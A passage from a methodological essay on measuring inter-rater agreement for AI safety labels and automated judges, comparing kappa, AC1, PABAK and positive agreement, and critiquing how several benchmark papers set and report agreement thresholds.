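The threshold for acceptable agreement should depend on the consequences of wrong labels. A developer can't judge from a description such as "substantial" whether the raters agree well enough for a particular purpose.

If the developer trains a model on individual flags, positive agreement is the most relevant figure. If the developer decides that a second rater should reject no more than one flag in five, positive agreement must be at least 0.80. For A and B it is 0.625, with an exact 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75, so they clearly fail even though their kappa is "substantial". The developer could improve the instructions, or train only on flags that two raters share. Systematic mistakes need a stricter limit than random ones, because a model can learn them. If C flags every mention of weapons, a model trained on C's labels may learn to avoid the subject.

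A headline safety rate depends on the rule for combining raters' labels. In the running example, the unsafe share is 2.0% if all three raters must flag an output, 3.5% if a majority must, and 9.5% if one flag is enough. These differences are larger than the sampling error on the majority figure, which is about 1.1 percentage points either way. The developer should choose the rule in advance and check whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion.

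Comparing the safety rates of two models also requires raters with the same standards. If rater A labelled the old model and rater C labelled the new one, the flag rate could rise from 4% to 7% without any change in the outputs. Cochran's Q across raters is the most important check for this comparison. The simplest precaution is to have the same people rate both models without knowing which is which.

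The natural threshold for checking an automated judge is how well people agree with each other on the same outputs. Percent agreement makes this threshold too easy to meet. A judge that passed every output would match A on 96.0% of them, while C matches A on 94.0%. But the judge's positive agreement with A would be zero, compared with 0.45 for C.

*DistressBench* (2026), which evaluates AI support for people in crisis, compares its judging panel with clinicians using both kappa and AC1. The panel agreed with individual clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with each other on both coefficients (kappa 0.732 against 0.640, AC1 0.780 against 0.690), so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used.

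The human labels have to be reliable before a grader is automated, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends establishing agreement among people first. *DistressBench* withdrew its human labels for whether individual turns in a conversation were safe and whether they were fit to send, because their kappas were about 0.03 and 0.05. The study of chatbot replies also left out fields on which the judge and the coder agreed too little, including one with a kappa of 0.54.

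A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. If the minimum positive agreement is 0.60, the estimate of 0.625 for A and B passes, but its interval extends down to 0.48. The cautious rule is to accept the labels only if the whole interval is above the threshold. When flags are rare, meeting this rule will often require more data.

### How this compares with published guidance

Reporting guides broadly support publishing more than one number. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), based on guidelines that Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, has 15 items on what to report. These include how researchers chose the sample size, who the raters were and whether they worked independently, as well as estimates with their uncertainty, a discussion of practical relevance and, if possible, detailed results. The checklist doesn't specify a coefficient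 or a threshold, so a paper could satisfy it with AC1 as its only agreement coefficient.

Menzner and Leidner's recommendations come closest to the four steps. They recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and publishing observed agreement, how often raters used each label, positive and negative agreement, and at least one alternative coefficient as a check. James prefers confidence intervals to p-values because a p-value does not show how precise an estimate is. James also asks researchers to analyse patterns of disagreement and describe how they recruited and trained the raters. The four steps keep two p-values, but only to test whether raters flag at different rates and whether their flags coincide by chance.

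The guide for radiologists recommends two or more indicators that "should point in the same direction". Checking whether indicators match is a poor test when flags are rare, because kappa and AC1 then differ by design. The guide is more convincing when it says that a level of agreement can be sufficient in one setting and not in another.

Researchers disagree more about what to do when one label is rare. Mathet and Widlöcher recommend pi or alpha, together with agreement on each category. They describe two doctors who each diagnose a rare disease in 10 of 10,000 patients, with only five patients diagnosed by both. The doctors agree on 99.9% of patients, but kappa is 0.50, which Mathet and Widlöcher regard as a warning about a real weakness in the diagnoses. They prefer a statistic that risks a false alarm to one that risks a false guarantee.

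Many recent papers switch to a more favourable statistic when kappa is low. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) adds PABAK only for its two rarest codes. It says that PABAK corrects for rarity, but with two labels PABAK only rescales percent agreement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure for ten codes that two people applied to 1,482 posts. Average AC1 was 0.93, while average kappa was about 0.51. But the paper also reports kappa and positive agreement for each code, so readers who disagree with the choice of AC1 can use those instead.

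*AnyGroundBench* (2026) publishes only percent agreement and AC1, and describes its AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect" on the scale that Landis and Koch wrote for kappa. With two labels, readers can recover Fleiss's kappa from these figures:

kappa = 1 − (1 − agreement) × (1 − AC1) / (agreement − AC1).

The paper reports 83% agreement and an AC1 of 0.782 for its surgical videos. If the checkers chose between two labels, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.23, or between 0.10 and 0.33 allowing for rounding, which is "slight" or "fair" on the same scale.

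*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* requires a kappa of 0.60, but accepts 90% raw agreement instead if the base rate is 85% or more. If two coders labeled 30 items at random, each choosing the common label 95% of the time, they would pass the raw agreement test about two times in three. The rule also seems to depend on which label counts as positive. One category with a base rate of 11.7% had 90.0% agreement, but it had to meet the kappa requirement and failed with 0.526. If the researchers had swapped its positive and negative labels, the base rate would have been 88.3% and the raw agreement test would have applied, even though the coders' judgments were the same.

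Weatherhead and colleagues set their thresholds in percent agreement and treat PABAK and AC1 as the meaningful coefficients for codes with a prevalence below 5%. Two of their codes with a prevalence above 5% show how a percentage threshold can favour the less reliable code. Both codes were for vague plans to check information, one in a restaurant scenario and the other in a medication scenario.

| Code | Percent agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | 90% threshold |
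|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague checks, restaurant | 94.0% | 0.61 | 0.64 | Pass |
| Vague checks, medication | 89.3% | 0.77 | 0.85 | Fail |

The positive agreement figures can be calculated from the published percentages and kappas. The medication code failed because the models used it more often, which gave them more opportunities to disagree, but they were more consistent when they used it.
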